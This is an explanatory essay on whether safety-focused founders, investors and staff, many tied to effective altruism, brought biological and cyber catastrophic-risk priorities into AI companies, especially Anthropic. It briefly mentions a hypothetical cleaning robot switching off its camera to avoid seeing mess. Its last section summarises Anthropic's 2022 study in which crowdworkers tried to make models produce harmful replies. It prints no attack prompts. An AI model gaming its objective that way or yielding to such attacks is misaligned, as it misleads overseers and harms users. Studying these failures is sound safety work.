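# How safety-focused founders and researchers brought catastrophic-risk priorities into AI companies

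## What is being claimed, and where did the worry about biology and cyberattack come from?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. A few companies build the most capable ones, which the industry calls frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish rules about what people may do with their models and what staff must check before a release. For several years the rules dealt mainly with offensive text, such as slurs, harassment and sexual material. From 2023 they also covered weapons and cyberattack. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September of that year, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Both are frontier safety policies, meaning published rules that require a company to put safeguards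 in place if a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving competent help with a biological weapon.

The companies' rules could have focused on other harms. In 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, whose principle on safe systems covered discrimination, narrow use of data and independent audits. Two years later California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill about AI incidents that cause mass casualties or very large financial damage, but the governor vetoed it. Wang (2024) compared the two texts in *Contesting AI Safety* and concluded that a model could satisfy either one and still fail the other. The companies wrote mass-casualty dangers into their own rulebooks in 2023, before the California bill existed, which raises the question of why they did so and why then.

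Well before any chatbot was good enough to be useful to a criminal, some founders and early employees of AI companies worried that technology could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity. According to the carrier claim, companies took up catastrophic-risk priorities because people who already held them founded, joined or advised those companies. One rival explanation is that companies talked about catastrophe as a regulatory strategy, to steer lawmakers toward rules that suit large firms. The other is that the models improved until help with pathogens and hacking became a real prospect, and any sensible company would have written similar rules whoever ran it.

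The carrier claim comes in stronger and weaker forms. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who spent ten years inside the movements in question and now criticises them. Torres thinks the profit motive explains half or less of why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist. Torres attributes the rest to a bundle of ideologies whose followers expected machines more intelligent than people to bring either utopia or extinction, and thinks hardly anyone would now be discussing such machines without those ideologies. This is a claim about why the companies exist, and it leaves open much of what is in their rules. The extinction Torres describes happens by accident, through a machine with the wrong goals, and doesn't require a terrorist or a virus. Someone could fully believe in that danger and still see no reason to test whether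 a chatbot knows virology, so the carrier claim needs a separate account of how biology and cyberattack became concerns.

### The vocabulary

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk, as companies use the phrase in their policies, is a much wider category that covers risks of mass death or very large economic damage. An attack that killed fifty thousand people would be catastrophic but would not come close to ending humanity. Someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to want rules against mass-casualty weapons, and so does a public health official who has never thought about extinction. The phrase "catastrophic risk" in a company document is therefore weak evidence of what its writers believed.

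Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it prioritises existential risk. The news agency AFP, in an explainer carried by The Standard in October 2026, traced its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone willing to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad. Its early institutions dealt with poverty. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance in 2007 to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do, and in 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Catastrophic risk later became one of the movement's three large causes, alongside global poverty and factory farming. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who defends the movement, calls catastrophic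 risk the most controversial of the three. A neighbouring movement, rationalism, formed on web forums around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a machine far cleverer than people might kill everyone. Many people belong to both movements.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. Company policies usually treat the four as one category, although the people in this history worried much more about biology than about the other three.

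Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other tools, such as a search engine. If 10 of 100 volunteers produce a workable plan for a hard laboratory task with a search engine alone, and 15 of another 100 do so when they also have the model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a 50 percent increase in successes. Reasonable people can disagree about which figure should alarm a company. The concept exists because of the objection that dangerous information is already public. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies AI safety circles, told Hendrix that instructions for bioweapons have been on the internet since it began, and she pointed to unresolved arguments about the physical work of making one. Measuring uplift addresses the first point, because the uplift is zero if search already supplies everything the model does. It does less to address the second unless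 researchers run the test in a laboratory.

### Biology was on the list before language models mattered

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, spent 2014 looking for causes it could fund for years at a time. It grew out of GiveWell and got most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In early 2015 its staff published a ranking of global catastrophic risks, with biosecurity at the top. They judged it the risk on their list most likely to cause a massive disruption to civilization, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence".

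In their ranking, staff considered the threat, whether a philanthropist could do anything useful about it, and whether the field had enough work to keep a specialist busy. Biosecurity did well on the last two. Governments spent heavily on it while private donors spent little, so a modest grant might improve how public money was used. Some measures would help against natural pandemics soon and against engineered pathogens later. The work also involved global, national and local bodies, which made it too complicated for a generalist. Hiring a full-time biosecurity specialist became the organisation's highest priority.

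The same post was more tentative about AI. The staff had begun to investigate but paused when they learned that another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, was planning a conference on the subject. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to research on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy was unsure what would be left for it to fund. Its concern was the "unintended consequences" of advanced AI. Biology and AI were separate items on the same list in 2015, and the post doesn't suggest that an AI system might help someone make a pathogen.

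Five years later, the same two entries topped a list by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can. In his book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He estimated the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at about 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. On these figures, AI and engineered pandemics account for roughly four fifths of the total risk.

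Ord explained his reasoning in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers service with roots in effective altruism. He got the AI figure by multiplying two guesses, a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. His figure for natural pandemics is low because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk per century must be very small.

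That argument does not apply to engineered pathogens, which are new. Ord's risk estimate for them is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, and he attributes the difference to intent. Evolution favours viruses that spread, and makes them deadly only so far as killing the host helps them spread, whereas a weapons designer can aim directly at killing. Ord worried more about state weapons programmes and cults that might want everybody dead than about scientists who make pathogens more infectious in order to study them, because the scientists' results stay fairly close to the wild type. He noted, though, that a cult has far fewer resources than an army. His view does not depend on language models. But a lack of skill is one of the things that holds cults back, so a machine that supplied skill would matter a great deal to anyone who shared his view.

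Ord warned readers not to take his numbers as objective or precise, and said they were meant to convey the right order of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes. Critics on the movement's own forum have argued that his figures for both engineered pandemics and AI are far too high. The accuracy of the numbers matters less than their ranking for the history of company rules, because a reader who took the book seriously in 2020 came away thinking that AI and engineered disease were the two great dangers of the century.

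Some in this circle held that even a much smaller probability would justify the attention. They reasoned that the value of reducing a risk equals the reduction in probability times the number of lives at stake, and extinction puts every future life at stake. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) applied this argument to bioweapons and estimated a cost of between 10 cents and some tens of dollars for each year of life saved. As the paper concedes, the calculation works only for someone who counts people not yet born. It also needs a starting probability, which nobody has measured. The paper rejected the extreme conclusion that health budgets should go to extinction risks, citing smallpox eradication, which cost less than $300 million and probably saved millions of lives.

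People with no stake in effective altruism had come to worry about engineered disease on their own. The Biological Weapons Convention, a global agreement against such weapons, predates the movement by decades, and Japan had used plague against China in the Second World War. Diseases had also escaped from laboratories, including SARS from a Beijing institute in 2004 and foot-and-mouth disease from a British research site in 2007, which leaked again after repairs. By 2015 life scientists were arguing heatedly in public about dual-use research, which can be used to protect or to harm. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, a contribution to that debate whose reasoning does not involve AI, treats bioterrorism and accidental release as the two things to fear and their probabilities as guesswork. It calls for public health experts and ethicists to join scientists in deciding which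 experiments to allow.

The profession also had committees, budgets and access to government. In 2015 current and former policymakers, academics and security experts met four times as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense to assess how ready the United States was for biological threats. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy appeared, *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defined the worst biological events as ones that might endanger civilization's long-term survival. The paper came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security nonprofit, and its definition is close to Ord's concern.

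Biodefence experts became less independent after 2015, however. Open Philanthropy made a grant to that same Study Panel and later supported work on disease surveillance and the governance of dual-use research through its biosecurity programme. A biodefence expert who warned an AI company in 2023 might have become worried through government service, the new philanthropic money, or both. Expert concern from before 2015 is therefore much clearer evidence that the worry had more than one source.

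### Cyberattack came by another route

Open Philanthropy did not include cyberattack among the risks it discussed in its 2015 post. Ord's interview has chapters on topics including asteroids, climate change, nuclear war and AI, but none on hacking. The worry about AI and hacking took shape elsewhere, partly at a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 of experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the workshop's findings and their own subsequent research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

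Brundage and colleagues' central argument about cyberattack is economic. A criminal can send the same crude message to a million people, or study one victim and write something convincing, a technique called spear phishing. The tailored message works better but takes far more labour, so attackers have to trade scale against effectiveness. An AI system that does the research and writing loosens that trade-off. They expected three results. Existing attacks would take less labour, so more people could carry them out and more targets would be worth attacking. New attacks would become possible, such as impersonation by synthetic speech. And attacks would become better targeted and harder to trace. The first result is the idea of uplift, though not under that name, five years before the companies wrote it into policy.

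The 2018 report covers digital, physical and political security. Its summary illustrates physical security with drones and hijacked vehicles, not pathogens. Its scope was also narrower than extinction risk, since Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years and left out races between developers. They distinguished their subject, intentional harm, from AI safety research, which they described as dealing with unintended harm. They remarked that algorithmic bias had so far received more attention than deliberate misuse, which was neglected even among people who wrote about the social effects of AI.

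The report has 26 contributors. Seven belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and four to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two research centres that regularly studied human extinction. Three were at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic. The report lists people in order of contribution, with Clark third and Amodei last. Another contributor, Helen Toner, was at Open Philanthropy. But two came from Endgame, a computer security company, two from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and one from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

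Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI researchers borrow practices from fields with longer experience of dual-use problems, with computer security as their main example. These included red teaming, in which a team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weak points, and responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw warns those who can fix it before telling the public. They also suggested risk assessments before publication and central control of access to sensitive systems. Companies that now run a frontier red team, a group that tests the newest models for abilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, are using a method from computer security, regardless of who persuaded them to adopt it.

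This makes cyberattack the harder case for the carrier claim. Every large software company employs security staff who already know that criminals use software, so Google or Microsoft could have arrived at rules about AI and hacking without employing anyone who had read Ord. But a software company has no ordinary reason to employ people who think about pathogens, so if beliefs brought in from outside made a difference anywhere, they more likely did so in biology.

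### How the worry spreads

The carrier claim requires a way for ideas to move from seminar rooms and web forums into companies. The closest thing to an ethnography of that process is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who developed the work at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. Ahmed had seen the same tightly knit circle at Bay Area conferences for years. She and her colleagues began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the circle's causes, and she wanted to know what would happen when an insular group became rich. His fortune turned out to rest on fraud and his fund collapsed within the year, but the community kept growing.

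Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups concerned with effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They studied four ways it sustains itself, which reinforce one another: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, AI safety research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from the same circle, ends up building language models at a company, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Their main claim about its influence is that members have spread across industry, universities and policy organisations, so their views keep reaching the wider debate.

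A survey by a funder in the field supports the first half of that student's story. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that when 329 respondents named their top four influences in 2023, a quarter included a university group, 20% 80,000 Hours, 12% effective altruism conferences and 11% Yudkowsky's writing. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's own team financed. The funder has an interest in that last figure, and a survey of people whom these programmes reached cannot show how many others came to the subject without them. It does show that the recruitment path exists and that a few institutions account for much of the recruitment.

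There is also quantitative evidence of insularity. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, which focuses on control and extreme risk, and ethics, which focuses on bias and accountability. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and about 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers in the sample had published work that mixed both vocabularies.

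Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. One of those strengths is outside checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication or third-party audit of its central claim. The sample was small and had only one coder. Still, if outsiders seldom test a community's claims, agreement among many of its members about bioweapons is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may all be relying on the same few arguments.

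Ahmed's evidence covers the community's own habits, not how companies drafted their rules. It shows that people who shared these ideas joined AI companies in some numbers, but it cannot show that any of them wrote a rule or that the rule would have been different without them.

### Five checks

Five kinds of evidence can help to separate the carrier claim from its rivals.

| Check | Supports the carrier claim | Counts against it |
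|---|---|---|
| Belief on record beforehand | A dated statement about biology or cyberattack from before the policy | Only recollections from after it |
| Authority over the text | The believer wrote the policy, approved it or could block it | The believer had no hand in it |
| Timing | The rule followed the believers' arrival and preceded the dangerous ability | The rule followed closely on a test result, a hearing or a bill |
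| Comparison with other companies | Companies without such people wrote no such rules, or did so late | They wrote similar rules independently at the same time |
| Cost | The company kept the priority when it lost money, time or staff by it | The company dropped the priority once it became expensive |

Evidence that a founder's beliefs shaped a company rule needs to concern the risk that rule covers. A founder's old essay about runaway superintelligence is poor evidence for the origin of a rule about pathogens. The 2018 report is better evidence that Clark and Amodei were worried about cyberattack, but Amodei's name at the end of a list of 26 is weaker evidence than a paragraph in his own words.

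*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) looked at six years of activism by AI workers and traced their successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power, which came from heavy demand for a small supply of skilled people. A researcher whom a company cannot replace may shape its policies without having formal authority over them. That power can shrink as the supply of researchers grows, so the influence they had in 2020 may not last.

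Timing is the weakest check on its own, because new rules in 2023 fit all three explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, policymakers turned to AI safety in the months that followed, and models were improving quickly throughout. Timing helps most where dates within the year differ, or where someone proposed a rule privately long before it appeared.

Comparing companies can also mislead. Suppose a company without safety-focused founders adopts the same rules a year later. Any company might have done so once the models were good enough. It is equally possible that the later company copied the earlier one, in which case the earlier company's founders caused both sets of rules, the second indirectly. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence about whether the later company read or borrowed from the earlier one's rules.

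What a company gives up for a priority is mainly a test of its sincerity. If a priority has never delayed a release or lost a customer, an outsider can't tell whether it is a real conviction or good publicity. When a company abandons a priority under pressure, that gives some support to the regulatory-strategy account, but believers may still have written the original rule and later lost the argument.

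For all five, membership of a movement does not prove a belief. Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. Some computer science professors took Bankman-Fried's money only because it paid for a semester without teaching. Torres, who argues that ideology built these companies, concedes that many of their employees reject it or have never noticed it. The lack of a stated link does not prove disbelief either, since Ahmed and her colleagues found forum posts in which people advised one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement, but AFP noted in The Standard that Karnofsky once shared a home with him and later married his sister Daniela, another Anthropic founder. Neither the denial nor the family tie shows what he thought about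 pathogens in 2022. What he wrote and signed before September 2023 is better evidence.

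## What did Anthropic's founders believe before they wrote a safety policy?

Seven people from OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021: Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. By the time the company published its first safety policy in September 2023, they had customers, investors and a reputation to look after, so the record from before 2021 is the best evidence of what they believed.

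### What each founder had on record

In 2010, as a student, Dario Amodei became the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He wrote then that giving away a significant part of his income was part of his mission to make the world better, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*. He also publicly explained his decision to give $10,000 to VillageReach, a nonprofit that improves access to vaccines. At the time, signers promised to fight poverty in developing countries. Giving What We Can widened the pledge to improving the lives of others in 2014, as Infobae reports, and gifts to reduce catastrophic risk could count from then on. Amodei's signature is good evidence that he took effective altruism's approach to charity seriously from very early on, but it is not evidence of his views on extinction or pathogens.

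In 2016 he and Olah, who both worked at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four co-authors. The paper was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It set out five research problems, using a cleaning robot as the running example. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only dirt, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess. It might need more human checking than anyone has time to do, try something dangerous while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one it trained in.

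The founders discussed the paper years later in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation that Anthropic published. Amodei recalled that people used to talk about AI safety in very abstract terms, and that he and Olah wanted to connect it to the machine learning of the day. One of the pair remembered talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, to win support for publishing. That speaker called the paper "almost a kind of political project" and thought its list of problems had not held up very well, though it had persuaded people that the subject was real. This is an early example of the carrier claim, since two people who already held a belief lobbied their colleagues until their employer let them publish it. However, that belief was about AI systems going wrong, while the 2023 rules were largely about people misusing them.

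Amodei moved to OpenAI, then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy made it a grant in 2017), and started a safety team. In 2017 he, Brown, the researcher Paul Christiano and others published a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one, a second program learns to predict these choices, and the first program is trained to score well on the predictions. The researchers needed human judgements on less than 1% of what the program did. The founders say they built larger and larger language models inside a safety team because they wanted to apply the method to human values, which required a program that could follow a conversation. They also say they wanted to forecast progress in AI so that others would take them, and safety, seriously.

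Clark had been a journalist. He remembers drawing graphs of progress in image recognition in 2014 and failing to interest editors in them. He left for OpenAI in 2016, after people emailed him to say he was making the worst mistake of his life. He says that reading research papers, at work and at home in the evening, convinced him that AI would matter enormously. He became OpenAI's policy director and, like Amodei, contributed to the 2018 report on malicious use.

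A year after that report, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. It held back the full version because of possible misuse and released larger versions in stages until November. One founder remembered sitting in an English airport, getting the model to write fake news articles, and messaging Amodei that it might have huge policy implications. The worry was that strangers would use a model to deceive people on a large scale. That is much closer to the later company rules than the cleaning robot example is, though it did not involve weapons. OpenAI as a whole made the decision to hold GPT-2 back, including people who stayed when the founders left, so it cannot be treated as evidence of a belief unique to Anthropic's founders.

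There is less evidence about the other founders' early views. Olah worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a neural network, which again mainly reflects a concern that machines will behave in ways their makers did not intend. The evidence for Brown's early interest is mostly his own recollection. He says he told his advisers in 2016 that he wanted to help with AI safety but was not great at maths. Some answered that he would have to be superb at decision theory, the formal study of choice, and others doubted that any very powerful AI was coming. He hesitated for six months, until OpenAI staff told him that an engineer could help. iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*, citing Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, reports that he went on to lead the engineering of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Brown and Clark have both signed the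 Giving What We Can pledge.

Daniela Amodei worked in nonprofits and international development before spending five and a half years at Stripe, a payments company. She considered returning to public health but chose OpenAI because it was a nonprofit with a large mission and, in her telling, a bit of a mess that needed a manager. Critics quote a page for her 2017 wedding to Holden Karnofsky that described the couple as excited about effective altruism, but she came to the problem of misuse through ordinary commercial practice rather than philosophy. At Stripe she had also run trust and safety teams, which stop customers from using a service for fraud or abuse, and after GPT-3 she asked her colleagues at OpenAI whether they had heard of trust and safety. If her experience shaped Anthropic's later rules, some of their content came from the payments industry.

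Two of the seven founders, Kaplan and McCandlish, came from physics and left very little on record about AI's dangers before 2021. Kaplan was a tenured professor of theoretical physics at Johns Hopkins University. Asked why he works on AI, he answered that he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. In April 2025, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, he recalled a car journey as a doctoral student when he and Dario Amodei discussed how to thoroughly investigate which charities do the most good, but that story is about charity, not AI. McCandlish, whom Kaplan helped to recruit, is known from before 2021 mainly for technical papers. Both may well have shared their friends' fears, but nothing dated before 2021 establishes it.

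Ben Mann, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, made the plainest declaration of belief in a 2019 blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". The word "now" suggests that he came to the movement as an adult with a career, after he had learned to build AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls him a co-founder, while Inter Capital's list of seven founders leaves him out. He was in any case an early and senior colleague.

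### Why they left OpenAI

The whole group quit OpenAI in 2020. Its members told Vox in 2023 that they had wanted to build a company that put safety first from the ground up. OpenAI declined to comment. They justify building powerful models themselves by arguing that safety research needs something to experiment on. Kaplan said that 15 years as a theoretical physicist had taught him that "theorists have no clue what's going on", and that researchers need contact with a real object. For AI that object is a frontier model, which very few organisations can afford to make. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) attributes a shorter version of the argument to the founders, which is that the best way to keep powerful models safe is to develop them first with safety in mind.

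The journalist Karen Hao gives a less flattering account in her book about OpenAI. She reports that several of the group, including Dario Amodei, complained to individual board members about Sam Altman, the chief executive. They believed he had already settled the terms of a deal with Microsoft and the release of GPT-3 while letting objectors think they still had a say. Hao accepts that the quarrel was partly about safety, but thinks it was also about power, and that Amodei wanted more control over AI so that he could develop it according to his own values. One person who left with Amodei also told her that the group was "on a clock", because their own research implied that each new generation of models would cost far more than the last.

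These two accounts fit together, because someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone has an unusually strong reason to want to control it. Hao's sources describe a somewhat bitter personal falling-out, which undercuts the idea that the split was purely a dispute over principle. But she does not suggest that the fears were invented to justify it.

A harsher criticism comes from people who share those fears. They say Amodei's circle sped up the technology it was afraid of, first at OpenAI and then by founding a competitor. Their argument starts in January 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and colleagues published their work on scaling laws. These formulas relate a model's performance to the amount of text it learns from, the computing power used to train it, and the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that store what it has learned. A company can use them to estimate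 how much a larger budget will improve a model before it spends the money. By publishing the work, four of Anthropic's seven future founders made that information available to every rival.

GPT-3 followed the same year, with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Some colleagues argued for smaller steps, which they thought more scientific and predictable. Amodei thought OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible and then wait before releasing it, to leave time to make it safe. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, sooner than he had wanted. DeepMind then put more of its resources into language models, and researchers at Meta and in China asked for money to do the same.

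The main defence is that if OpenAI had not done it, someone else soon would have. A related argument is that pausing creates a "hardware overhang". If people stop building larger models while chips keep improving, whoever starts again can advance very suddenly, which leaves less time to adapt than steady progress would. Christiano, who had worked on the feedback method with Amodei, has written that in hindsight he thinks this effect was real. Hao's reporting weakens the first argument, because she found that Google's leaders and Chinese investors did not commit large sums until ChatGPT had appeared. But Amodei's circle did not act alone. Alec Radford had built the first GPT, and Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who did not leave with Amodei, all backed the larger model. The critics are probably right that the group brought the technology forward, but nobody can say with any confidence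 by how much.

The carrier claim is that founders brought catastrophic-risk priorities into AI companies, while the rival explanation credits better models for the safety policy. If the founders helped make the models good enough to be dangerous, the rival explanation isn't fully independent of them, because they would have contributed to both the danger and the policy.

Albergotti notes that critics have also accused Anthropic of using safety to consolidate its power and raise its valuation. The dates count against the simplest form of that charge, because *Concrete Problems* appeared about five years before Anthropic was founded, when its authors were still trying to persuade colleagues that the subject was respectable. A subtler form remains possible, since sincere people can find that a belief suits their business and then state it more loudly or follow it more selectively.

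### The first investors

Some of Anthropic's early investors had the same worries. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped set up the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and the Future of Life Institute. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million and valued the company at $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). His contribution to the round is not public, and later rounds diluted his stake.

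Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested early, though the Associated Press does not give the amount. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, represented the investors from that first round on Anthropic's four-person board in July 2023, two months before the safety policy.

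By far the largest sum came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies invested $500 million. After his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its estate sold the stake for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by July 2023, so about a third of its money had come from one champion of effective altruism. Investors' beliefs aren't evidence of what the founders believed, but they help explain how the founders could describe themselves as worried about catastrophe and still raise money at a stage when the subject might have put off an ordinary venture fund. Google's $400 million suggests that by 2023 the company could also attract investors with no particular attachment to the cause.

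### Fifty or sixty people out of 5,300

Journalists have tried to measure effective altruism's presence at Anthropic by counting staff who signed the Giving What We Can pledge. The Wall Street Journal found at least 50 current and former staff among the signers, and the Financial Times found more than 60, a figure that Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* repeats. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, so by these counts the movement seems to account for only about 1% of the company.

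That percentage is close to meaningless. The signers include people who have left, such as Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, while the 5,300 are all current employees. The company has also grown enormously. If, to use invented numbers, 15 of the signers already worked there when it had 150 employees, they would have made up a tenth of the staff, and that share would have shrunk as the company hired, even if none of them left or changed their mind. The share in 2023 is more relevant to the origin of a rule from that year, but neither newspaper counted it. The totals also don't separate people who signed before they joined from people who signed later under the influence of colleagues, and only the first group could have brought those beliefs into the company.

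The pledge is also a poor measure of this belief. Many signers care about malaria or farm animals, and plenty of people who fear extinction have never signed it. These reports do not name Olah or Kaplan among the founders who signed, and a paper such as *Concrete Problems* is much better evidence of Olah's views than a pledge would be.

The main problem with a headcount is that it treats every employee alike, when a small number of people set a company's rules and several of them were signers. Three of the seven founders (43%) have signed, about forty times the rate for the company as a whole. Other signers include Dario Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit; Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that govern how Anthropic's model Claude behaves; and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, according to Madata and Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!* (2026).

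Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The comparison is rough, because three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, who may have come to meet other guests rather than for the ideas, and because Transformer has its own ties to this world, getting most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The gap is large enough to matter despite both caveats, but it describes 2026, when a company with Anthropic's reputation would attract such people anyway.

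### The Amodeis' denials, and the first check

Both Amodeis distance themselves from effective altruism. Dario says he is not part of the movement. Daniela told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". By then her husband, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, was working at Anthropic. Askell, once married to William MacAskill, told Wired that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme there.

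There are good reasons to avoid the effective altruist label. Bankman-Fried's conviction in 2023 damaged it badly, and The Standard noted that many in the Trump administration blame the movement for what they regard as exaggerated fears about AI. A person can also sign a pledge at about 27 and later drift away from the people who wrote it, so Dario's statement may be accurate about the present. Daniela's is harder to accept at face value, since few people are better placed to know what the term means and whether anyone still uses it. On the movement's forum, where members complained that she was being evasive, one Anthropic employee wrote that the company was vastly closer to effective altruism than almost any other large firm, and that the quotations alone gave a misleading picture. The denials concern membership in the movement, whereas the first check requires a dated statement about biology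 or cyberattack from before the policy.

Anthropic's founders were clearly concerned about AI risk in general before they wrote a safety policy. Amodei and Olah co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and the group had spent years at OpenAI on work it regarded as safety research. The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" is partial evidence that Clark, and to a lesser degree Amodei, were also concerned about cyberattacks.

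None of the founders' known papers, pledges and decisions from before 2021 concerns biological weapons. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and moved in circles that ranked engineered disease next to AI as a risk, but his training and associations don't establish what he believed. If the founders did bring a concern about biological weapons to Anthropic, the evidence has to come from the 32 months between the company's founding and its safety policy.

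## How did biological and cyber risk enter Anthropic's written rules?

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), published before ChatGPT appeared, describes how Anthropic's staff tried to make the company's own models misbehave. They hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each worker chatted with a model and tried to make it say offensive or harmful things. After every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

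The researchers used these choices to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Amodei and Christiano had helped to develop at OpenAI. They collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Models with this training became harder to attack as they grew, but the others did not, even when the researchers gave them a long prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

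Reviewers then read 1,000 of the conversations and gave each up to two labels from a list of 20. The five most common were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying and harassment. Terrorism and organised crime was among the rarer ones. The researchers had drawn on industry moderation guidelines to compile the list. They also interviewed trust and safety professionals about how to protect the workers, and thanked Daniela Amodei, who had run trust and safety teams at Stripe, for her help. This supports the idea that some of Anthropic's early practice came from ordinary commercial platforms.

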